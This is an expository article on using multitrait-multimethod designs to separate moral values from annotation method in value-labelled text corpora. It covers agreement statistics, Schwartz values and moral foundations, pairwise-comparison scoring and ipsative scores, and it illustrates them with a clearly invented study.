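# Separating moral values from annotation method: multitrait-multimethod designs for value labels

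## Why agreement between annotators does not show what they measured

Researchers who study moral language, and developers who train or test language models on it, use texts with value labels. A value label marks a text as expressing a particular moral value, such as care or respect for authority. The annotators who assign the labels may be crowdworkers, trained students, experts or language models. The usual check on their work is whether different annotators give the same text the same label.

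Annotators may agree because they saw the same value in the text, or because they reacted alike to a question they all saw in the same format and order. A multitrait-multimethod design separates these two sources of agreement by measuring several values with several methods on the same texts. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed the design for psychological tests, where a "trait" is a quality of a person, such as honesty or assertiveness. For value labels, the value replaces the trait and the text replaces the person.

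### Value labels and where the values come from

Annotators might be given this invented text: "The nurse let the boy in after visiting hours so that he could say goodbye to his father. The matron was right to discipline her." An annotator looking for care finds it in the nurse sparing a child distress, and one looking for authority finds it in the approval of the matron's right to enforce the rules. If annotators answer yes or no for each value, both values get a yes. They could instead rate each value from 1 to 5, compare the text with a second one, judge the nurse's conduct, or write a few sentences in their own words. These are different formats. Format is one part of the method, which is everything about how a label is produced except the value itself, including the wording and order of the questions and the type of rater.

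Most of the values come from two lists. In 1992, Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. He named ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He held that they form a circle of related motivations, which researchers divide much as colour names divide the colour wheel. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into 19 narrower values and reported that people's answers distinguished all 19 in 15 samples from ten countries.

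The other list comes from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to a handful of intuitions. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, measured five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A later revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, used the revised list to label 16,123 Reddit comments, with at least three trained annotators on each. In their manual, care covers intuitions about avoiding emotional and physical harm to others, and authority covers deference toward legitimate authorities and people of high status.

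Values on either list can be correlated with one another. Neighbours on Schwartz's circle should correlate, and Trager and colleagues note that several foundations regularly occur in one comment. A correlation between the labels for two values may therefore come from the values themselves or from the annotation method, and the correlation alone does not show which.

### Agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how strongly, annotators give the same labels to the same items. The simplest figure is the percentage of matching labels, but two annotators who answer "no" to almost everything will match on most texts whether or not they read them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

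$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, keeping their own overall rates of "yes" and "no".

The calculations throughout use an invented data set of 200 texts, with three values and three formats. Suppose two annotators answer yes or no for care and for authority, and their disagreements are split evenly.

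| Invented label | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 50% | .80 |
| Authority | 10 | 170 | 20 | 90% | 82% | .44 |

The annotators match equally often on both values, but kappa for authority is little more than half as large because authority is rare in these texts. Similar gaps occur in real data. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various social distinctions. They matched on 90.6% of texts for age and 89.6% for body weight, but the kappas were .812 and .690. On Landis and Koch's 1977 verbal scale, the first is "almost perfect" and the second is "substantial". This gap arose because the two raters' overall rates differed, not because they were confused about clear cases.

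Rarity is a constant problem when labeling moral values. In the Reddit corpus, a majority of annotators found purity in only 323 comments, about 2%. Trager and colleagues report mostly low kappas, but medium to high agreement with a coefficient that adjusts for prevalence and bias. For two annotators and a yes/no label, that coefficient is $2p_o - 1$, so both invented labels would score .80. Whether agreement looks strong or weak therefore depends in good part on the choice of formula.

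Published agreement figures for moral labels vary widely. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which collects passages that use moral language to press a demand, is at the upper end. Two annotators with a background in linguistics gave a yes/no verdict on each candidate passage and reached a kappa of .71. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate agreement on every foundation in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets and 23 trained annotators, with the lowest agreement on authority, loyalty and purity. Low agreement could equally come from rare labels, vague guidelines or honest differences between readers, so these figures do not show that annotators measured care well and authority badly. The .71 comes from two people with similar training answering one question in one format, so it does not show whether a different question would have picked out the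 same passages.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree with one another while they all misread the concept, share a faulty assumption or take an ambiguous instruction the same way. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several interviewees knew about this problem but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect to see it. One interviewee's team, which was labeling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, decided to label longer stretches of text to raise agreement. This discarded part of what the team wanted to measure, because a stereotype that came up three times in one exchange then counted only once, and she thought the repetition mattered to listeners.

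Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a shared habit. If two annotators mark authority whenever a text mentions a judge, a police officer or a parent, and never otherwise, their kappa is 1, but they have measured only whether certain nouns appear. The correction removes only the matches expected if the two answered independently at their usual rates, and annotators who respond to the same words in the same texts do not answer independently. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who judged sentiment from keywords instead of reading closely.

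### Every measure joins a value to a method

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit", a particular content combined with a procedure that could also be used to measure other contents. For example, crowdworkers' ratings of care on a five-point scale are one such unit, and experts' pairwise comparisons of care are another. Scores vary partly with the content and partly with the procedure. Campbell and Fiske consider scores invalid to the extent that they reflect the procedure.

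In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at .63, which seemed absurdly high. He attributed this to halo, a rater's general impression that influences the ratings of all the separate qualities. Texts can have a halo too, so annotators who admire the nurse in the invented example may rate her story higher on every value they approve of. What counts as method depends on the researcher's purpose. A readiness to say "yes" gets in the way of measuring care, but it is the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence.

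Annotation projects tend to blur the distinction between reliability and validity. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. They treat the two as regions on a continuum, since methods can be more or less alike.

Ordinary inter-annotator agreement is close to the reliability end of the continuum, as the Reddit corpus shows. Its 27 original annotators were all undergraduate research assistants, trained for two months through lectures, discussions and practice rounds. The team then kept five of them, partly because they agreed with the others. Trager and colleagues warned that maximising agreement can inflate it artificially, and told annotators not to fall back on stereotypes just to match each other. But the five still shared a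 manual, an interface and a training course, so their methods were about as similar as methods get. Experts and crowdworkers who use the same rating scale differ a little more. Crowdworkers using a rating scale and experts making pairwise comparisons differ more still, and agreement between them would be much better evidence that both methods measure care.

Such agreement between unlike methods is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different values can be told apart. In Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, convergent validity means that concepts that should be related in theory are in fact related, and discriminant validity means that concepts that should not be related are not. Discriminant validity is easy to neglect, and none of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees reported checking it.

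A measure can also fail by correlating too highly with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of ordinary mental alertness. Three of the social subtests, which dealt with memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. But the social comprehension subtest correlated at .48 with the ordinary comprehension subtest, and the two vocabulary subtests correlated at .47. The social subtests therefore did not measure a separate social ability. Similarly, an authority label that correlates highly with a loyalty label may not measure a separate value, however well its annotators agree.

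Convergence also requires agreement across texts on each value separately. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic tools that score online posts on psychological scales. The tools gave similar profiles within a single post, with a mean correlation of .71, but their scores for the same trait across posts had a mean correlation of .06. The paper takes the similar profiles as a sign of convergence and attributes the .06 to differences in the absolute values the tools produce. That explanation is doubtful because correlations ignore differences in absolute level. Profiles can match merely because some scales run high in nearly every post, and such a match doesn't show which posts express more of a trait than others.

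### A score in three parts

The argument becomes exact if one writes a text's score on a value as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{value part} + \text{method part} + \text{error}$$

The value part is what the text expresses of that value. The method part is what the format, wording, order and rater type add to or take from this text's score. Error is whatever belongs to one rater on one occasion. Suppose the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances, $\sigma^2_V$, $\sigma^2_M$ and $\sigma^2_E$, add up to 1. Two raters who use the same method on the same value then share the value part and the method part, and only their errors differ. The correlation between their scores is

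$$r = \sigma^2_V + \sigma^2_M$$

If that correlation is .80, the value may account for .70 of the variance and the method for .10, or the other way round. More raters of the same type will not help, because averaging over them shrinks the error and leaves the method part where it was. (A method that raised every text's score by the same amount would not affect the correlation at all. The trouble comes from method effects that differ between texts, as when raters on a scale give emotional texts high marks for everything.)

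Measuring the same value with a second method solves only part of the problem. The correlation between care ratings and care comparisons includes variance from the value and from whatever else the two methods have in common. That shared method variance could be large if the same crowdworkers did both tasks, and a single correlation can't show how large. The two methods could also agree because both respond to something broader than care, such as how morally heated the text is, and detecting this requires measuring a second value.

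When many values are measured by one method, the correlation between two of them, such as care and authority, includes both their real overlap and variance from the rating method. Campbell and Fiske discuss an example from Burwen and Campbell's 1957 study of 57 people, in which an apparent general attitude to authority was mostly a product of the interview. In interviews, attitudes toward one's father and toward one's boss correlated at .64. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a check-list of descriptive traits, the correlations were .19 and .08. Attitude toward the boss in the interview correlated at −.10 with attitude toward the boss on the check-list.

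Subtraction is possible with at least two values and two methods. Campbell and Fiske illustrate it with made-up correlations, and the score model shows what each correlation contains.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | Contents under the score model |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | .57 | Trait variance + overlap between methods |
| Different traits, same method | .51 | Method variance + overlap between traits |
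| Different traits, different methods | .22 | Overlap between traits + overlap between methods |

Subtracting the third row from the second leaves .29, the method variance that the two methods do not share. Subtracting the third row from the first leaves .35, the variance that belongs to this trait and not to the other. Both subtractions assume that reliabilities are comparable and that a method affects every trait alike. Later statistical models relax some of these assumptions.

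The .22 is still ambiguous, and it can be the largest part. Campbell and Fiske cite data on knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each tested with verbal and pictorial items. One estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, 21.5% to the form of the items and 11.5% to their content. The general factor might be practical experience that helps with both subjects, or skill at multiple-choice tests, because both forms used that format. A study of value labels that used two versions of a rating scale would have the same problem. The methods and some of the values have to be really different.

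One objection comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Care measured by rating and care measured by comparison would then be different concepts, and a weak correlation between them would not count against either measure. Campbell and Fiske reply that researchers need some convergence between distinct procedures, not complete congruence, and that with a single procedure nobody can tell the trait from the method. Their reply seems right for value labels, since people who use these labels want to describe the text, not a five-point scale.

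The practical objection is stronger. Trochim says the design has been little used since 1959 because it requires researchers to measure every trait with every method and doesn't produce a single coefficient. He suggests leaving methods out of the individual study and relying on replication with other methods. That takes less work, but replication needs comparable data, and Harvey and colleagues found that annotation guidelines are often missing or too inconsistent for researchers to compare existing corpora.

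So a team that wants to separate value from method usually has to design its own study that measures each value with each method. It must choose values and methods that differ enough, score the formats so that their results are comparable, choose its rater types, and keep order and wording from varying with the values. Then it must interpret the correlations, estimate how much of each label comes from the method, and judge whether the study supports its claims.

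## Planning the study: what is scored, which values, how many methods

A correlation compares two columns of numbers, so planning starts with deciding what each row represents. In a study of value labels, the rows are usually texts. They can also be people or language models, but correlations between the same labels then measure something different.

### Texts, people or models

Suppose 50 crowdworkers rate 200 texts for care and also describe the moral point of each text in their own words. Averaging over the crowdworkers gives each text one care score from the ratings and one from the descriptions. The correlation between these scores across the 200 texts shows whether texts with higher care ratings also have descriptions that mention care more often. Averaging over the texts instead gives each crowdworker two scores, and the correlation across the 50 crowdworkers shows whether people who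 give high care ratings also mention care often. If language models replaced the crowdworkers, the second correlation would describe differences between models.

These correlations can differ completely. Write rater $r$'s rating of text $t$ as

$$x_{tr} = \mu + a_t + b_r + e_{tr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_t$ is how much more care raters find in this text than in the average one, $b_r$ is how much higher this rater scores everything, and $e_{tr}$ is the rest. If every rater sees every text, averaging over raters adds the same $b$ to each text, so only the $a_t$ affect the correlation across texts. Averaging over texts leaves only the $b_r$. Two formats can therefore rank the texts alike and the raters quite differently. Some formats even rule out a unit. In pairwise comparison every rater must pick one text from each pair, so no rater can find more care overall than another.

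The unit of analysis also determines the number of cases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 language models about their own behaviour, giving each model every item 30 times, and collected 258,097 responses. He weighted the responses so that each model counted once, which left 25 cases. Repeating the items makes each model's score more stable without adding cases. The models' self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with human ratings, with a 95% interval from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The 25 models are also not fully independent, because models from the same developer share training data.

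Other studies of models have the same imbalance, with many queries or test items but few models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports about 31.8 million queries to 106 models, or about 300,000 per model. *GYROval* (2026) describes a benchmark with 3,000 dilemmas and compares it with published safety scores for 28 models.

Texts are easier to obtain. A correlation of .40 across 200 independent texts has a 95% interval of about .28 to .51. Comments by one author or from one thread are not independent, for much the same reason that models from one developer are not.

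The texts must also vary on every value. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range on a trait lowers all its correlations, and that this does more harm when the range is narrower for some traits than for others. Purity is so rare in Trager and colleagues' Reddit comments that a random sample of 200 would contain about four cases. A team can add texts with a rare value. But if it collects one batch of care texts and another of authority texts, it builds a negative correlation between the two values into the sample, so it also needs texts with both values and texts with neither.

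### Near and distant values

A measure may be easy to distinguish from one trait but hard to distinguish from another. Campbell and Fiske's example is social poise, which is easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests but should also be distinguished from leadership. They found a real case in ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students on 22 traits. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but at .48 with their teammates' ratings of their talkativeness. That was the only one of 42 comparison correlations to exceed .46, so assertiveness would have passed every comparison if the study had left out talkativeness.

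Neighbouring values can be hard to separate with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's ten values. Each portrait describes a person by what matters to them, such as being rich, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. The original has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses 21. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed the survey's data from 20 countries and could not separate three pairs of neighbouring values, whose estimated correlations were .94 to .97. In ten countries, the estimated correlation between conformity and tradition exceeded 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and shows that the statistical model was wrong. Davidov and colleagues merged each pair into one value.

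Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, blamed the choice of portraits. Factor analysis, the method behind these estimates, corrects for how loosely the items for one value hang together. With two items per value, the correction is roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{within 1}} \times r_{\text{within 2}}}}$$

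In the British data, the two power items correlated at .305 and the two achievement items at .587. Power items correlated with achievement items at about .42 on average. Dividing this average by the geometric mean of .305 and .587, which is also about .42, gives an estimated correlation between the two values close to 1. The correction was large because the two power items had little in common: one was about wealth and the other about respect and obedience.

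Knoppen and Saris then compared the survey's selection of items with items that resembled each other more closely, using samples of 397 and 321 German students who had answered all 40 items.

| Neighbouring values | Survey, 20 countries | German students, survey's selection | German students, more similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | .94 | .89 / .84 | .56 / .52 |
| Conformity and tradition | .97 | 1.0 / 1.0 | .53 / .52 |
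| Universalism and benevolence | .95 | .71 / .68 | .60 / .56 |

The result for power is convincing, because the new items are about being in charge, which is close to what power means. The results for universalism and tradition are weaker because, as Knoppen and Saris concede, their new items for universalism measure only equality and those for tradition measure only humility. Their test of tradition also represented the survey with items on religion and custom, although their own list of the survey's items includes one on being humble and modest.

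Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, repeated the analysis on a representative German sample of 1,966 people. They largely confirmed its results, but tradition and conformity still correlated at .76 after they had removed or reassigned the problematic items. They then gave 325 students a new questionnaire with three items for each of 11 narrower values. The highest correlation between any two values was .58, between security and conformity. That figure somewhat understates the overlap, because they had first dropped two items that also measured a neighbouring value in the same data.

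Merging neighbouring values loses the distinction the researcher wanted to study, and choosing similar items narrows what the value covers. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013) found the same problem in the full 40-item questionnaire and proposed splitting the ten values into 15. Universalism, for instance, covers tolerance, social concern and care for nature, so items that cover all three will not correlate strongly with one another.

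A team writing an annotation manual can define care broadly, to include kindness, or narrowly, as preventing harm. Either is defensible, but the definition must be the same in every format. If the rating question is about harm but coders of free-text answers also count kindness, a weak correlation between the formats may only reflect the difference in definitions.

A small pilot can show which values are neighbours in texts. The questionnaire studies do not settle this. They used a single format, so some of the correlation between neighbours may be method variance. Their participants were also describing themselves, and two values that people tend to hold together may not appear in the same texts.

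A study therefore needs at least one pair of values that are close according to theory or the pilot, to make the test hard. It also needs a pair that should be unrelated. Campbell and Fiske recommend including unrelated traits because they make the matrix easier to interpret. If two such traits still correlate when different methods measure them, the methods are probably not independent.

### How different the methods should be

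Campbell and Fiske recommend using methods with no prior reason to think they share variance. If such methods are unavailable, they suggest varying the material, the setting, the judges' role and the scoring method. One of their examples, from Carroll's 1952 data on five personality traits, allows a rough comparison of these changes. People completed a long questionnaire, rated themselves and were rated by their peers. The table gives average correlations; those in the first row were calculated from the published matrix.

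| Methods compared | What differs | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and self-rating | Form | .52 | .27 | .25 |
| Self-rating and peer rating | Rater | .39 | .16 | .23 |
| Questionnaire and peer rating | Form and rater | .33 | .14 | .19 |

Correlations between scores for the same trait were .19 higher when one person supplied both scores than when both the form and the rater changed. But correlations between different traits were also .13 higher, so about two-thirds of the extra agreement was not specific to the trait. A team that reported only the same-trait correlation of .52 would have overstated its evidence.

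For value labels, a sensible ranking from most alike to most different is:

1. the same scale with a reworded question and the same raters;
2. the same scale with other raters of the same type;
3. a different format with the same raters;
4. a different format with other raters of the same type;
5. a different format with a different type of rater, such as crowdworkers' ratings and experts' codes of free-text answers.

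The middle of this ranking is uncertain. In Carroll's data, changing the rater lowered agreement more than changing the form, but Contreras found the reverse. When humans and language models judged the same outputs on the same statements, their scores for the 25 models correlated at .51 on average. When the models described themselves by rating statements and by choosing a response to a scenario, the two orderings of the models were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −.067.

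A result like that −.067 is hard to interpret with only two methods, because one or both may have failed, or the quality may not be a single thing. Campbell and Fiske accept two clearly distinct methods as the minimum for convergence. A third method takes more work but helps to locate a failure. If two unlike methods agree and the third disagrees with both, the third is the one to check first.

### Size, cost and planned gaps

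A study of $T$ values by $M$ methods produces $TM$ measures and $TM(TM-1)/2$ correlations. Two values by two methods give only six correlations: two between methods for the same value (the validity diagonal), two between values within the same method, and two between different values across methods. Three values by three methods give 36, with nine, nine and 18 of each kind respectively. Campbell and Fiske's 22 traits by three methods gave 2,145, too many to print. Large matrices also contain more chance exceptions to the expected pattern, especially among closely related traits.

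The cost depends mostly on the slowest method. In Contreras's study, language models judged all 2,500 outputs, but 151 people rated only 300 of them, with about three ratings per output. He paid $2.50 a session, or roughly $380 in total. Collecting as many human ratings per output for all 2,500 would have cost about $3,100.

Using an expensive method on only a subset of the texts is a simple case of planned missing data, in which researchers decide in advance which cells of the grid to leave empty. They should choose the subset at random, or at random within bands that cover the whole range of scores. Sending only the clearest texts to the expensive method distorts its correlations with the other methods.

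Statistical methods can then use every available label without discarding texts that lack some. Beierlein and colleagues did this after a layout mistake led 28% of their students to overlook one item. They had to assume that the students who missed it were a random group. A planned design doesn't need that assumption because the missing labels are chosen at random.

The saving reduces precision, since each correlation depends mainly on the texts that have both measures. Suppose two cheap formats cover all 200 texts and an expensive one covers 100. A correlation of .40 has an interval of about .28 to .51 between the cheap formats, and about .22 to .55 if it involves the expensive one. If each text instead gets two of three formats in rotation, the team saves a third of the labels, but every cross-method correlation is based on about 67 texts and the interval widens to .18 to .58. The total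 sample size can obscure this loss of precision. One value benchmark in *GYROval*'s survey drew on 681 people, but each pair had data from only 46 of them on average.

### The invented study

The invented study correlates scores across 200 short texts, each by a different author. Authority was rare in the invented yes/no labels, so the team treats those labels as a pilot and replaces some texts with ones that express more authority. Some of the new texts also express care and others don't, so that all the values vary across the sample.

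The study measures care, fairness and authority. Moral foundations theory groups care and fairness together as concerns for individuals, and places authority among the values that bind groups. Care and fairness are therefore hard to tell apart, while authority should be easier to distinguish from either. The team writes one definition of each value and uses it throughout the study.

The three formats are a rating scale, pairwise comparison of texts and coded free text. Each format has its own group of crowdworkers, all recruited in the same way, so no individual's habits carry over from one format to another. In the free-text format, crowdworkers describe what the writer of the text approves or condemns and why. The question does not name the values, and trained coders mark the values in the answers without seeing the original text.

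| Invented format | Task | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Rate each value from 1 to 5, five crowdworkers per text | 3,000 ratings |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose the text that expresses more of a value, ten comparisons per text and value | 3,000 choices |
| Coded free text | Five written answers per text; two coders mark three values in each | 1,000 answers and 6,000 codes |

Comparing every text with every other would take 19,900 choices per value, so the team uses 1,000 randomly chosen pairs per value, arranged so that every text appears ten times. The team leaves out a fourth format, vignette judgments, which would raise the number of correlations from 36 to 66. The invented study collects free-text responses for all 200 texts so that every correlation has the same number of cases, though free text would be the obvious format to collect for only some of the texts.

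## Scoring ratings, comparisons, vignettes and free text so that they can be compared

To correlate the three formats in the invented study, the team has to turn each format's output into 600 scores, one per text for each of care, fairness and authority. The scores don't need a common unit, because stretching or shifting a set of scores leaves its correlations unchanged. But they must have the same meaning. A care score can show how much care a text expresses compared with other texts, or compared with the fairness and authority in the same text. Correlating one kind of score with the other gives misleading results.

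### Rating scales

On the five-point scale, a text's score is the mean over its raters, some of whom give high numbers freely while others rarely go above 3. These habits drop out if every rater sees every text. In the invented study, however, 50 crowdworkers each rate 20 texts, so every text has its own panel of five. Its mean rating is

$$\bar x_t = \mu + a_t + \bar b_t + \bar e_t$$

where $\mu$ is again the overall average and $a_t$ the text's own departure from it, $\bar b_t$ is the average leniency of the five people who happened to rate it, and $\bar e_t$ is the remaining noise. The same five people rate the text for all three values, so a lenient panel raises its care, fairness and authority scores together.

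Suppose that real differences between texts have a variance of .50, leniency .25 and noise 1.00, and that two values are unrelated. Averaging over five raters cuts the leniency variance to .05 and the noise to .20, so the two values correlate at .05/.75, or about .07. With one rater per text, they would correlate at .25/1.75, or .14. The team can remove most of this leniency effect by subtracting each crowdworker's own average over all 20 texts, but only if the team assigns texts at random. Otherwise a crowdworker with 20 mild texts would look strict, and the correction would erase a real difference. The correction does not remove halo, because a moving story can impress all its raters alike.

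Ratings also tend to crowd at one end of the scale, which researchers call end-piling. People rating their own values place nearly all of them toward the "important" end. Ratings of texts are more likely to crowd at the bottom, because most texts express little or no purity, for example. Either way, the scale stops distinguishing between the items crowded together. In studies of two questionnaires about personal values, the Rokeach Value Survey and Kahle's List of Values, people who picked their most and least important values before rating the whole list spread their ratings more than people who only rated. Ranking the values first had a similar effect.

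Annotators could likewise pick the texts with the most and least care in a batch before rating the batch. But the rating task would then contain a comparison, so its agreement with a pairwise-comparison format would be weaker evidence.

### Comparing texts on one value

When crowdworkers choose between two texts, the simplest score is a count of wins, but each text meets only ten opponents, and one with weak opponents would win too often. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each text $i$ a position $\theta_i$ on a scale of care and assumes that

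$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

If annotators choose text A over text B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the texts' positions is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they also choose B over C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.20. The odds for A over C are then 9 to 1, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 90% of the time. A computer finds the positions that make all 1,000 observed choices for a value most probable. Only the gaps between positions affect the predictions, so the team can set the average position to zero.

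A text that wins all ten of its comparisons would get an infinite score. The usual solution is to assume in advance that scores follow a normal distribution, which pulls extreme scores toward the average. With a standard deviation of 1 and average opponents, an unbeaten text gets about 1.6, and a text with eight wins gets about .9 instead of 1.39 (ln 4).

Ten comparisons give only a rough estimate of a text's position. Comparisons are most informative when the two texts are evenly matched, and even ten of those would leave a standard error of about .63. If the true positions have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability of the scores is at most $1/(1 + .63^2)$, or about .71. The real figure will be lower, because many random pairs are unevenly matched and the positions of the comparison texts are also uncertain.

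Comparisons remove leniency, but they can introduce a preference for whichever text comes first. They also don't remove halo. If one text is more dramatic than the other, crowdworkers may choose it for care, then for fairness, then for authority. Changing from ratings to comparisons therefore removes the correlation between values caused by leniency, but may leave a larger correlation caused by halo.

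### Whether the choices fit one scale

The Bradley-Terry calculation produces scores even when no scale exists. Suppose annotators usually find more care in A than in B, more in B than in C, and more in C than in A. No set of positions on a scale can reproduce those choices, but the calculation still gives three scores, probably close together. Choices that contain no such cycle are called transitive.

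In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' moral choices are transitive. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence vignettes, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was morally worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. For each choice, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "1" or "2" instead of collecting repeated answers.

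In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted all 21 choices, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least .5. When the threshold was .9, only eight sets fitted a ranking, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered whether a model might use different rankings at different times, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

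Thirty-six of the 60 sets of choices formed a ranking. If a coin decided each pair, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible outcomes, or about one in 416, would form a ranking, so the models' choices clearly have some structure. But reversing the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. The .5 threshold is also much looser than the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the threshold allows any win rate for A over C from 50% up, whereas Bradley-Terry predicts 90%.

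When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the vignette sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets, so averaging hid the inconsistency. Bradley-Terry scores from pooled choices average in the same way, so a consistent scale is not evidence that any annotator or any single way of asking would produce it.

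Ranking texts by how much care they express may be easier than ranking different kinds of wrongdoing, so human annotators might not fail as often as these models did. The invented team can find out by having crowdworkers judge all 45 pairs of ten texts many times. Ten texts form 120 groups of three, and random choices would make about 30 of those groups circular. The team can also fit the model to most of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest, or fit it separately to the pairs shown in each order. If the two orders give different positions, pooling them would hide the difference.

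### Comparing values within one text

The team could have shown crowdworkers one text at a time and asked whether it expresses more care or more authority. This is also a pairwise comparison, but it shows only which value dominates in a text, whereas choosing between texts places every text on a scale of care. When crowdworkers choose between values, the scores of all the values in a text add up to the same total as in any other text. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

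Ratings become ipsative if a researcher subtracts each text's average across the values, as with these two invented texts.

| Invented text | Care, fairness, authority | Mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious letter | 5, 3, 4 | 4 | +1, −1, 0 |
| Mild remark | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | +1, −1, 0 |

The letter expresses more of every value, but the two texts end up with identical scores. Subtracting a rater's average over many texts keeps this difference, because a single text can still score high on every value. Researchers call both operations "centring", so a report on value labels should specify which average was subtracted.

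Ipsative scores also force values to correlate negatively. If $k$ scores always have the same sum, the variance of that sum is zero. When the scores all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their average correlation is $\bar r$,

$$0 = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar r\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation is therefore −.50 for three values, −.25 for five and −.11 for ten, regardless of what the annotators saw in the texts. Suppose that care and fairness ratings correlate at .60 and that each correlates with authority at .20, with equal variances. Subtracting each text's mean rating changes these correlations to about −.13, −.66 and −.66. Care and fairness are still the closest pair, but the new correlations no longer show that all three values tended to occur together.

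The constraint also affects correlations with other formats. If the three ipsative scores vary equally, their correlations with any outside measure must add up to zero. If care ratings correlate at .50 with ipsative care, then their correlations with ipsative fairness and ipsative authority must sum to −.50. The constraint alone can therefore produce much of a pattern that looks like excellent discriminant validity.

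Ipsative scores are useful when the question is about priorities. They can be collected through ranking, paired comparisons or best-worst scaling. In *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008), participants saw all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values and indicated how much more important one was than the other. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*, proposed best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important item from a set. Subtracting a value's "least" choices from its "most" choices gives scores that sum to zero for each person. Measuring how much care a text expresses requires comparisons between texts instead.

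### The dispute over ratings and rankings

Researchers who study personal values have argued for decades about whether people should rate or rank values. Supporters of ranking say it forces people to distinguish between values they regard similarly, while ratings let them call everything important. Supporters of ratings reply that some people hold several values equally, and that ranking makes them invent a difference.

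Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings and rankings using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports results from the same experiment for 973 parents. The survey randomly assigned people to different forms of a question about 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. On two forms, people chose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. On another form, they rated each quality on a five-point scale.

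The two methods put the 13 qualities in almost the same order of average importance, with a rank correlation of .966, but they gave very different results for how people differ. In the rankings, qualities that express self-direction and those that express conformity lay at opposite ends of a single dimension. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively, and self-direction and conformity formed two factors that correlated at .678. According to the report, this is because people favour different regions of the scale, so someone who rates self-direction highly tends to rate conformity highly too.

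*The Measurement of Values for Children* compares ratings with rankings by splitting the two rating factors into a shared part, the tendency to rate everything high, and a contrast between self-direction and conformity. The two factors correlate at .678, so the shared part accounts for 84% of their combined variance and the contrast for 16%. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 27% of the differences in this contrast but 44% in the corresponding dimension from the rankings, so the paper leans toward ranking.

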